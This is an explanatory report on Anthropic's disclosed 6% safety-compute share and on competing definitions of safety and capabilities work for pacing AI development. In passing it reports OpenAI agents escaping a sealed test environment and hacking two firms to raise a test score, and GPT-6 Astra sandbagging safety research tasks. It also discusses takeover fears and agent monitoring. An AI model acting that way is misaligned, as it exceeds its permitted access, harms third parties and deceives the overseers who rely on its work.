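# Anthropic's measure of compute spent on developing frontier models and making them safe

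## Why Anthropic began publishing measurements of its own AI development

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published a set of figures about how it develops them. It estimated that about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work during one week in July. Compute means the chips, and the time they run, that a company uses to train, test and operate AI. Anthropic also described its methods so that other frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) could produce similar figures.

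People outside a lab can test a model once the lab has released it, but they have had almost no way to learn how many chips the lab is using to develop the next one, or what it is using them for.

### What a frontier lab does with its compute

Compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so a thousand chips running for a day supply 24,000 chip-hours. Time used to serve customers can't also be used to train a new model, and even very large labs have to choose between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for research, training and inference (running a trained model) at the end of 2025. The best-resourced frontier developers together probably accounted for less than half.

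The best-known use of compute is the training run, which produces a new model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes its two stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of text and gets better at predicting it. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. It learns in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. For example, a model can continue a half-written recipe after pretraining, and after reinforcement learning it can answer a cook who asks what to use instead of eggs.

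Labs also spend compute on experiments. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers come up with ideas and write code to test them, and the chips run the tests. Suppose a researcher suspects that more chemistry textbooks in the training data would improve a model's answers about medicines. The researcher could train two small models, one with the extra books and one without, and ask both the same questions. Many such ideas fail, but testing them still uses compute.

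A newer use is the internal agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task for the lab's own staff. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays an example from Anthropic. A data pipeline breaks overnight, and in the morning an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, deals with any new faults, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. Each step is inference, and it counts as internal inference because the lab is the user.

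External inference serves customers, for example by turning someone's rough notes into a polite letter to a landlord. Safeguard classifiers run alongside it. These are models that screen the traffic of deployed systems for misuse. If a user asks for help getting into a stranger's email account, a classifier can flag the request or stop the reply. Screening also uses chips, and it needs more of them as traffic grows.

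In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate how a hypothetical company might divide its compute among these uses. Roughly a fifth goes to serving customers, about two thirds to capabilities research (work that makes models more capable), 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, and the remaining 7% is idle.

Safety research can use the same chips and kinds of jobs as other AI research. One researcher might train a small model to find out whether it will lie about its mistakes, while another tries out a faster learning algorithm. A log of chips and hours would look much the same for both, so measuring safety compute requires finding out what each job was for. Anthropic's figure is a share of AI R&D compute, which includes research and building models but not serving customers.

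### The post of 17 September

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements and gave a snapshot of the company's results for each.

The first is how much AI R&D is done by AI. In August, Claude led 26% of this work at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that a person sets a high-level goal and supervises while the model does most of the job. The second is how well people oversee the agents. About 30,000 were working inside the company at any moment in August, and automatic monitors blocked around 0.002% of their more than one billion decisions. As 杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, this figure is not an error rate. The third is how the lab allocates its compute. Anthropic reported the 6% and a share of about 12% for R&D that AI agents largely carry out themselves.

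Headlines focused on the first number, with Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, a typical example. The compute figure drew less notice, though it is the most directly based on something physical.

Anthropic said it wanted to inform the public. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as writing that labs should do all they can to keep the public nearly as well informed as they are themselves. Anthropic had set out the idea some months earlier, in its May agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its unit for studying AI's effects on the world (Anthropic, 2026). It promised there to share what it could learn from its position inside a frontier lab, and it listed AI-driven R&D as one of the agenda's four areas.

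A later post, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, argued that public benchmarks were not enough and that evidence from within AI companies was needed. Some benchmarks were becoming too easy to track further progress. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from roughly 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum score fifteen months later. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task a model can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Even a harder benchmark would measure only what a model can do in a test, not how much faster a lab is moving because its staff use the model every day.

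### The calls for a slowdown

The September figures appeared during an argument about whether labs should slow down. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a sealed test environment onto the internet, then hacked at least two other firms, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the breach alarmed even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development. Altman said it had forced the company to pause its model training, and later told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust.

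A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier labs published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing here means deliberately delaying the development of AI with a given capability. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would require. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, and by early August Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 signatories. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They worried that automated research would speed up progress while competition kept every company from slowing down.

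The letter asked governments to prepare the means of slowing down. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point thezvi stressed while endorsing the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Amodei feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. The second reason was the OpenAI incident. The damage had been small, but Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with what people want, could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei also thought that within 6 to 12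 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

The essay also addresses what researchers would do with the extra time. In 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, Amodei saw little use for one because the models of the day could hardly act on their own or deceive anybody. Studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the behaviour that researchers need to study, so on this view an extra year or two would allow real progress. Under pacing, as Amodei uses the term, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

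Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab lets outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step would be hard without measurements, because labs need a quantity to limit and a way to tell whether the others are keeping to the limit. Anthropic published its measurements within days of the essay, and Wheatley describes them as helping to flesh out the plan.

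Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, but others distrusted its source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published the same day as the measurements, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, since it was beating OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

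Karpf was criticizing the essay, but the same doubt applies to the measurements, because Anthropic chose what to measure and reported the results itself. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months both warns governments and advertises Claude to investors. 吕 adds that publication puts pressure on competitors, since a lab that does not do the same may look as if it has something to hide. Anthropic therefore had commercial as well as public reasons to publish. This does not make the figures wrong, but they will be more credible once somebody else has checked them.

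### Why Anthropic chose compute

According to Wheatley, Anthropic gave three reasons for tracking compute. Compute is the main input to AI development. How developers allocate it shows where they are putting their effort and how that changes over time. Compute is also among the most verifiable inputs to AI R&D, so it could become "a critical lever in a future pacing effort".

Tadepalli's account of research supports the first of these, up to a point. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, but compute was never enough without researchers to supply ideas worth running. Now part of the research labour runs on chips too. When an engineer repairs a pipeline by hand, the work barely appears in the compute records, but when Claude does it, the work is recorded as internal inference. A compute measure will therefore capture more of a lab's total effort as agents take over more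 of the research.

Compute has an advantage over a company's statements about its priorities as evidence of where effort goes, because chips are scarce and a lab that gives them to one project has to withhold them from another. The measure is weaker for work that needs few chips. It barely captures, for example, a month that a researcher spends thinking through how a model might evade its monitors.

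The case that compute can be verified looks strongest when compute is compared with other measures. According to 吕, Anthropic concedes that the line between work AI collaborates on and work AI leads is partly subjective, so two labs could score the same week differently. Chips sit in buildings and draw power, and the systems that schedule them can record who used how many and for how long. The purpose of each job is harder to establish, and the share of compute spent on safety depends on purpose as much as on hours.

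In November, OpenAI's Pachocki suggested another measure when he proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A lab could hold its loss steady and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. A lab's compute records include the chips it uses for reinforcement learning, as well as those for pretraining and experiments. But compute is only an input, and a lab that finds a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips.

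Anthropic expects all of its September figures to shift if labs coordinate on pacing. Amodei argues that by slowing down together, labs could put more into safety without losing their commercial position, whereas a lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Anthropic chose the July split of compute while competing without such an agreement, so the split may be a poor guide to what it would do under one.

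## What Anthropic counted and what it reported

Anthropic's compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. The company estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI R&D that week went to safety research. It also gave a figure of about 12% for AI-driven AI R&D, meaning R&D that AI agents largely carry out. News outlets disagree about what the 12% is a share of. It is more likely that 12% of the compute used for agents' work went to safety, which would be about twice the rate for AI R&D as a whole.

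### The 6% figure

The 6% is safety research compute divided by all AI R&D compute, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. If a lab kept 100,000 chips busy on R&D for the whole week, a 6% safety share would equal 6,000 of them doing only safety research.

To calculate the numerator, someone has to decide which jobs were safety research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives two of Anthropic's rules. Work that improves both safety and capabilities does not count as safety, and neither does the compute that runs safeguard classifiers.

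These rules don't specify how Anthropic sorted everything else. Engineers could label each job when they submit it, a model could classify jobs from their descriptions, or the lab could sort by team. The choice would affect the results. For example, if a member of a safety team tested a faster training method, sorting by team would count the compute as safety, but sorting by job would not.

IT之家 describes a much fuller procedure for how Anthropic measured the amount of AI R&D done by AI than for how it measured compute. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Another lab could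 copy this procedure fairly closely, but for compute it would have only the two rules and would need to work out the rest.

The measured week ended one day before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment, and almost two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. The 6% figure therefore predates most of the public argument about pacing, and it can't show whether Anthropic moved compute towards safety afterwards.

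Anthropic calls its results a snapshot. They cover a single week, which can't show a trend and may not be typical. For example, a lab might use 100 units of R&D compute in a week, 6 of them on safety. The next week it starts a large training run that adds 50 units. The safety researchers use as much compute as before, but their share drops to 4% because the total has grown to 150. When the run ends, the share returns to 6%. A reader who saw only those weeks might conclude that the lab had neglected safety and then changed course. An average over several months would be much less sensitive to when training runs start and stop.

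### What the 12% is a share of

The morning after Anthropic published the figures, IT之家 reported that safety research took about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven AI R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (25 October) instead says that AI-driven work made up about 12% of all AI R&D compute.

IT之家 and EconoTimes report the figure differently. If IT之家 is right, 12 of every 100 chip-hours behind the agents' work went to safety, but the figure doesn't show how much compute the agents used. The agents' work used 12 of every 100 R&D chip-hours if EconoTimes is right, with no indication of how much of that was for safety.

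Anthropic's caveat supports the safety reading. Directly after the two percentages, IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers the estimates conservative because mixed-purpose work does not count as safety research. That is a good reason to think a safety share is too low, but it would not affect the agents' share of compute, which stays the same whether or not mixed-purpose jobs are labelled as safety.

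Some evidence supports the other reading. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. A lab considering such a limit would want to know how much compute its agents already use, so that would have been a natural number to publish. But a company can discuss a limit without disclosing its current usage, so I give this evidence less weight than the caveat.

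Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its R&D work in August does not show whether agents used 12% of the compute in July. Both figures could be correct, because work and compute are different quantities and Claude's role was growing quickly.

### What a 12% safety share would imply

If the 12% is a safety share, it puts a limit on how much of Anthropic's R&D compute went to AI-driven work. Let *a* be the fraction of AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, and let *s* be the safety share, in per cent, of all the other R&D compute. The overall safety share is the average of the two shares, weighted by how much compute each part used:

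6 = 12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)

Solving for *s* gives *s* = (6 − 12*a*) / (1 − *a*). Since *s* can't be negative, *a* can be at most one half. If agents' work had used more than half of the compute, the 12% of it that went to safety would alone have exceeded 6% of the total.

| AI-driven part of AI R&D compute (*a*) | Safety share of the remaining R&D compute (*s*) | Part of all safety compute that was AI-driven |
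|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 25% | 4% | 50% |
| 40% | 2% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is twice the first for any value of *a*, so agents' work made up twice as large a share of safety compute as of R&D compute overall.

Both percentages are approximate, so these results are slightly imprecise. If each percentage could be off by half a percentage point, the upper limit on *a* is between 44% and 57%. At *a* = 25%, the safety share of the remaining compute could be between 3.2% and 4.8%.

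The figure of 26% for work that Claude led comes from grading tasks, so it is not a sound value for *a*. Using it would make *s* about 3.9%. An agent might repair a data pipeline in an afternoon with very little compute, while a single training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Each would be a task in the index, despite the large difference in compute.

The limit on *a* is evidence of what Anthropic meant by "AI-driven". IT之家 reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the company's R&D work in August. If "AI-driven" had covered all of that work, and the work had used compute in proportion, *a* would have been above 90% and the two published shares would be inconsistent. So either "AI-driven" is a narrower category than "AI collaborated", or the small remainder of the work used around half of the compute. A narrower category seems more likely to me, though large training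 runs make the alternative less implausible.

Safety may have a higher share in agents' work than in the rest because safety researchers delegate more to agents than their colleagues do. Delegating may also be easier for them if their experiments tend to be smaller. But the same gap could appear without any difference in how the teams work. Suppose a lab uses 6% of its R&D compute for safety research and half for large training runs that people direct. Agents carry out everything else, including all of the safety research. Safety then accounts for 6 of every 50 units of compute that agents use, or 12%, which is double its overall share because the large training runs, the biggest use of compute for capabilities, fall outside the AI-driven category.

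The 12% is therefore weak evidence that automation favours safety. A reader would need to know which category Anthropic counted its training runs in to use the figure that way.

### Why Anthropic calls the estimates conservative

The safety share would be higher under a more generous rule, mainly because Anthropic leaves mixed-purpose work out of the safety total but keeps it in R&D compute. For example, training a model to recognise when it doesn't know an answer makes it more honest, but also more useful to somebody preparing a tax return.

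How much this lowers the safety share depends on how much mixed-purpose work there is. If mixed-purpose work took 10% of R&D compute, the safety share would be 6% with none of it counted and 16% with all of it counted. Counting half of each mixed job would give 11%. None of these is the only correct figure, but Anthropic's choice to count none of the mixed work gives the lowest.

The strict rule helps when a lab reports on itself, because the lab can't raise its score by pointing out that an ordinary product improvement also has a safety benefit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean the same way and would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work. But the rule only works if whoever sorts the jobs notices the mixed ones. If they count a mixed job as pure safety research, the 6% is too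 high.

Anthropic also left out safeguard classifiers, which may use a lot of compute because they run whenever customers use the models they protect. Larsen and Dean describe a hypothetical company that puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 4% into other research and 4% into classifiers. If all of the other research is about safety, the company's safety share without the classifiers is 4 out of 68, or 5.9%, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Including the classifiers in both safety compute and the total raises the share to 8 out of 72, or 11%.

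That company is an illustration, and Anthropic's classifiers may use a larger or smaller part of its compute. Still, two labs that use their compute identically could report 6% and 11% because only one of them counts classifiers. I think leaving classifiers out is reasonable for a measure of research, since screening traffic is part of running a product. But a reader who wants to know how much compute a lab uses to prevent harm would also need the classifier figure.

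According to IT之家, Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's overall effort on safety. This would be true even if Anthropic had classified every job perfectly.

### Whether protection against theft counts

Some descriptions of the measure refer to compute for "securing" models, which could mean either making models behave safely or stopping intruders from stealing them or breaking into the systems that run them. A lab needs to do both, but protecting a model from theft doesn't prevent it from lying to its users.

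EconoTimes refers to "safety work", and IT之家 uses the Chinese word 安全, which can mean safety or security. Neither mentions theft or intrusion, so it is unclear from these accounts whether the 6% includes protection against theft.

The difference may be small in practice. Much of the work of protecting a model is controlling who can access it, which takes staff and careful procedures but little compute. This could change if a lab set thousands of agents to search its own software for weaknesses, since every step they took would use compute. A lab that publishes a safety share should say whether the share includes that work.

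### What the published figures leave out

Both news accounts give Anthropic's compute figures as percentages, without chip-hours or any other absolute amount. A percentage can stay constant even when the amount of compute changes a lot. If a lab doubles its R&D compute and keeps its safety share at 6%, the compute for safety research doubles, and so does the compute for the rest of R&D.

The accounts also don't give the share of compute that serves customers, so a reader can't convert 6% of R&D compute into a share of the company's total compute. They don't list the projects that counted as safety research, so an outsider can't check doubtful cases. Nor do they break down the other 94% into training runs, experiments and agents' work.

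The amount of mixed-purpose work and the AI-driven fraction *a* would be the most useful additions for interpreting the two percentages. The amount of mixed-purpose work would show how much the 6% depends on a strict rule, and knowing *a* would reduce the table above to a single row.

Labs have a reason to keep some of this private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave outside researchers extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. It told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

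A project list could plausibly help a rival. A rival that learned how many chips Anthropic was using to test a new training method would also learn that the method was probably worth trying. I find it harder to see how a rival could exploit the total amount of mixed-purpose work or the fraction of compute behind agents' work.

Anthropic has committed to letting in outside evaluators, who are also to monitor these metrics, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They may therefore see details that the public does not. In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting the figures for the July week.

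### The compute metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed

Six months before Anthropic's post, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Two of them concern how a lab divides its compute and how much of its research budget it spends on compute.

One is the distribution of compute across AI R&D activities. Chan and colleagues expect automation to shift compute towards internal inference, as agents take over work that engineers used to do. If internal inference grew from a tenth of R&D compute to a third, that would suggest agents were doing more of the work.

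The other is the capital share of AI R&D spending, which is the percentage of that spending that goes to compute. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on everything else, mostly salaries. Its capital share is 80%. If it then raises its compute spending to $180 million and leaves the rest unchanged, the share rises to 90%. A rise like this could be a sign of automation, though training a bigger model would also raise the share.

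Chan and colleagues use both metrics to track the extent of automation. They recommend other methods for finding out whether automation helps safety research as much as capabilities research. These include testing AI systems on both kinds of task and asking staff how much faster AI makes them. Another option, which takes more work, is a randomised trial that compares people, AI systems and teams of both on the same tasks.

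Anthropic's safety share measures how much compute goes into safety research, not how much progress that research makes. The two could differ greatly if safety is harder to accelerate than capabilities, as Chan and colleagues suspect it may be. Researchers can usually tell whether a model has become better at programming, but it is harder to tell whether it has become safer, particularly if it may be hiding its misbehaviour. A lab that divided its agents' compute evenly between the two could therefore make less progress on safety than on capabilities.

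The 6% also can't substitute for a measure of the distribution of compute. A lab could move a third of its capabilities compute from training runs to agents without changing its safety share. If EconoTimes were right about the 12%, that number would be much closer to what Chan and colleagues wanted, since it would measure how much R&D compute went to agents' work.

Chan and colleagues consider both metrics relatively easy for companies to track, although someone still has to develop systems for classifying compute use. They are more cautious about publishing the metrics, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals, while independent researchers make estimates from public sources.

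Anthropic was more open than that when it published a figure under its own name, but it released only a small part of the distribution. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks for regular reports, verified by outside auditors, that separate AI R&D, safety research and external inference. Labs would first have to agree on which jobs count as safety.

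## Deciding which work counts as safety

Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of R&D compute: 60 on work that only improves safety, 860 on work that only improves capabilities, and 80 on work that does both. If the lab counts none of the mixed work as safety, its safety share is 6%. Counting half of it raises the share to 10%, and counting all of it raises the share to 14%.

The lab ran the same jobs in every case, and only the definition of safety work changed. Somebody has to choose a definition and apply it to every job, including jobs that fit no definition neatly. Anthropic used one for its July figures, and two November proposals for pacing each included another. Larsen and Dean wrote one of the proposals for the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and policy proposals about advanced AI, and Westover and Sheffield wrote the other.

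### What each definition is for

Anthropic wanted to report how much compute went to safety research. Its rule doesn't count work that is only partly about safety as safety research, so the safety share of the invented week's compute would be 6%.

Larsen and Dean want companies to move compute away from capabilities research, so they define capabilities work and leave safety as part of the rest. They count compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the same work also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and internal inference that supports any of these. Running an agent to write the code for a training experiment would therefore count as capabilities work.

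If "any" is read literally, very little research would count as safety. Somebody who finds out why a model lies about its mistakes has also learned something about building a better model. But Larsen and Dean describe their categories more loosely. Non-capabilities R&D may have "minimal" effects on capabilities, and internal inference counts as safety if it has no "significant" ones. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large gains in capabilities from compute it has labelled as something else.

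The choice between "any" and "significant" matters more to someone calculating a safety share. If half of the 60 units of safety work in the invented week slightly benefited capabilities, the share would be 3% under "any" and 6% under "significant". A lab that adopts this definition should say which word its staff applied. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

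Neither Anthropic's rule nor Larsen and Dean's counts the 80 mixed units as safety, but the two rules differ over research that improves neither safety nor capabilities. If a lab used compute to study how its customers' working hours have changed, Larsen and Dean would put the study in non-capabilities R&D, whereas Anthropic would have no reason to call it safety research. A reader therefore can't find a lab's safety share by subtracting its capabilities share from 100%.

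### Westover and Sheffield's definition

Westover and Sheffield set out to write a standard definition of "capabilities activities" that a law or voluntary commitment could use to restrict compute. They begin with the requirements the definition must meet.

The most basic requirement for a definition is that substantially restricting compute for the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. A definition that covered only large training runs would fail this requirement, because a lab could keep improving its algorithms through small experiments and apply all the improvements once it was allowed to train again. Lifland calls this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang".

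The restriction also has to work when companies change or reframe their work to avoid the label. For example, a team that filters training data shouldn't escape a limit by renaming its project "data safety". Finally, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply it, even if they disagree about how useful an activity is. Two experts might argue about whether a new set of geometry problems will make a model better at reasoning, and still agree that writing training problems is a capabilities activity.

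The simplest definition that meets all of these requirements counts everything an AI company does as capabilities. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition may be worth the trouble because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and lets them keep giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

They therefore start from the broad definition and exclude certain categories, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Their point about outside access implies that serving customers also counts as non-capabilities work. Building a button that exports a conversation as a document seems to be narrow product development, while training the model to write better documents does not. Similarly, testing whether a finished model will help someone track an ex-partner's phone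 looks narrow, but training it to reason more carefully about such requests might improve its reasoning in general.

Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both of the narrow exceptions if the definition proves hard to apply. That could still work for a limit on capabilities research, but without the exception for safety, all 60 units of pure safety work in the invented week would count as capabilities, and the lab's safety share would be zero no matter what its researchers did.

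Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives also suits a limit better than a share. A false positive is harmless work classified as capabilities research, and a false negative is capabilities research classified as harmless. They consider false negatives much worse because these allow AI progress to continue outside the restriction. If a regulator limits a lab to 200 units of capabilities research and the lab passes off another 20 as safety, it does 10% more capabilities research than the limit allows. If it wrongly counts 20 units of safety work against the limit, it has 20 fewer units left for capabilities research, which doesn't speed up AI progress.

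The same 20 units affect the safety share much more than they affect capabilities compute. In the invented week, moving them from pure safety to capabilities raises capabilities compute (including mixed work) from 940 to 960, or by about 2%, but cuts the safety share by a third, from 6% to 4%. Anyone who uses this definition to judge a lab's priorities will probably get a safety share that is too low.

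Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. If all the lab's literature reviews together take 2 of the 1,000 units, classifying every one of them wrongly changes the share by at most 0.2 percentage points, so the classification isn't worth arguing about. Such work can still be important, since a small experiment sometimes leads to a much better algorithm, but a limit on compute can't do much about work that uses hardly any. A lab should add up the compute for a whole activity before ignoring it, because ten thousand small jobs can use as much as one large one.

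### Seven hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to work that is hard to classify. Anthropic explicitly excludes running safeguard classifiers, and Larsen and Dean state which category classifiers and evaluations belong in. The other entries are inferences from the general rules.

| Work | Anthropic | Larsen and Dean | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Not safety | Capabilities | Capabilities |
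| Interpretability | Safety, unless it also improves models | Non-capabilities if effects on capabilities are minimal | Non-capabilities if narrow |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Safety, unless they also guide training | Internal inference, divided by effect on capabilities | Non-capabilities if narrow |
| Robustness training | Usually not safety | Usually capabilities | Usually capabilities |
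| Running safeguard classifiers | Not safety research | Separate category | Probably non-capabilities |
| Protecting model weights | Unclear | Non-capabilities | Usually too little compute to matter |
| Agents that do safety research | Depends on the project | Depends on the project and the jobs it starts | Depends on the project, unless compute is negligible |

Training a model to follow instructions is the clearest example of mixed work. If a user asks for a shorter wedding speech with all the jokes left in, a model that does exactly that is both easier to control and more useful. This training doesn't count as safety work under any of the definitions, although it helps stop a model from doing things nobody asked for.

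**Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a model, are useful for safety. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

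Some of these results have no obvious use in making a model more capable. Shone and Dunlap found, for instance, that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Other results are more ambiguous. Shone and Dunlap could also steer a model's behaviour through its neurons about as well as with trained methods, and a lab might use the same technique to make a model a better salesperson. The project would be capabilities work under a literal reading of "any positive effects", but probably not under "minimal". The choice of method also affects how much compute is being classified, since using the neurons requires no additional training, though many other interpretability tools need it.

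Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could do something harmful, such as break into a company's network. Larsen and Dean count evaluations as internal inference, which they divide into safety and capabilities. This division is difficult because one test can serve both purposes. For example, every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

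That result is a warning about how much AI research a model can do unaided, but it also measures progress on an ability the lab wants. How the lab uses the score is a better guide to classifying the evaluation than what the test contains. The evaluation is safety work if the safety team uses the score to decide how closely to monitor the model, but it becomes capabilities work once the training team uses the same score to choose between two versions of the model.

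Robustness training teaches a model to keep behaving well when someone tries to trick it. For example, a model might learn to refuse to explain how to open a neighbour's safe, even if the request is presented as a bedtime story. This training can be purely about safety, but it often makes the model more useful too. A model that ignores false instructions hidden in a web page is also better at booking a holiday.

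The compute used for robustness training is also hard to separate out, because a lab can mix the robustness examples into the training run for its next model. If 2% of the examples in a run teach the model to resist tricks, the lab could credit 2% of the chip-hours to safety. But examples differ in length and difficulty, and what the model learns from them may carry over to other tasks. Counting the whole run as capabilities work is simpler and follows the strict rules, but it leaves out some real safety work.

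**Safeguard classifiers** are easier to count when they run as separate jobs. Larsen and Dean propose that labs log monitoring as its own type of workload and record what it monitors. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer technique that is harder to count separately, in which Claude assesses its own conversations for misuse. After each response, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude replies with a brief assessment. This takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the chips' memory. On Claude Fable 5, the technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

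Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other classifiers. If a lab relied more on self-assessment, its classifier compute could shrink while its monitoring improved, because much of the screening would happen inside the jobs that serve customers. Building a new classifier is a research job, so it could count as safety research under Anthropic's rule, even though the daily use of the finished classifier does not.

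Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft doesn't make the model more capable, so Larsen and Dean's definition would not count it as capabilities work, but that alone doesn't make it safety research. The classification changes if a lab trains a model to find security holes, because the training makes the model better at hacking, even if the lab then uses it to check and protect its own systems.

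**Agents that do safety research** can start jobs that have a different purpose. Larsen and Dean propose that the log record which agent started each R&D job and which further jobs it led to. A person or model classifying the workloads could then follow the chain. If an agent studying deception pauses to develop a faster training method, the lab could use the log to count that part as capabilities work.

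The research itself can be mixed. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, though their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

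A method like this could help people control models whose work they can't fully check. It could also let a lab train stronger models on tasks for which it has no correct answers, so a strict classifier might well label it capabilities work. The decision would hardly affect the share here, because the agents used only about $18,000 of compute. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is 6,000 chip-hours, which a lab with 100,000 busy chips uses in under four minutes.

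Counting compute also doesn't show whether the agents did the work properly. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. A compute measure would count those chip-hours the same as if the model had tried its best.

### How much safety work also improves capabilities

A real lab may have far more or far less mixed work than the 80 units in the invented week. The best-known evidence of overlap is the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began partly as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Labs then used the technique widely in products.

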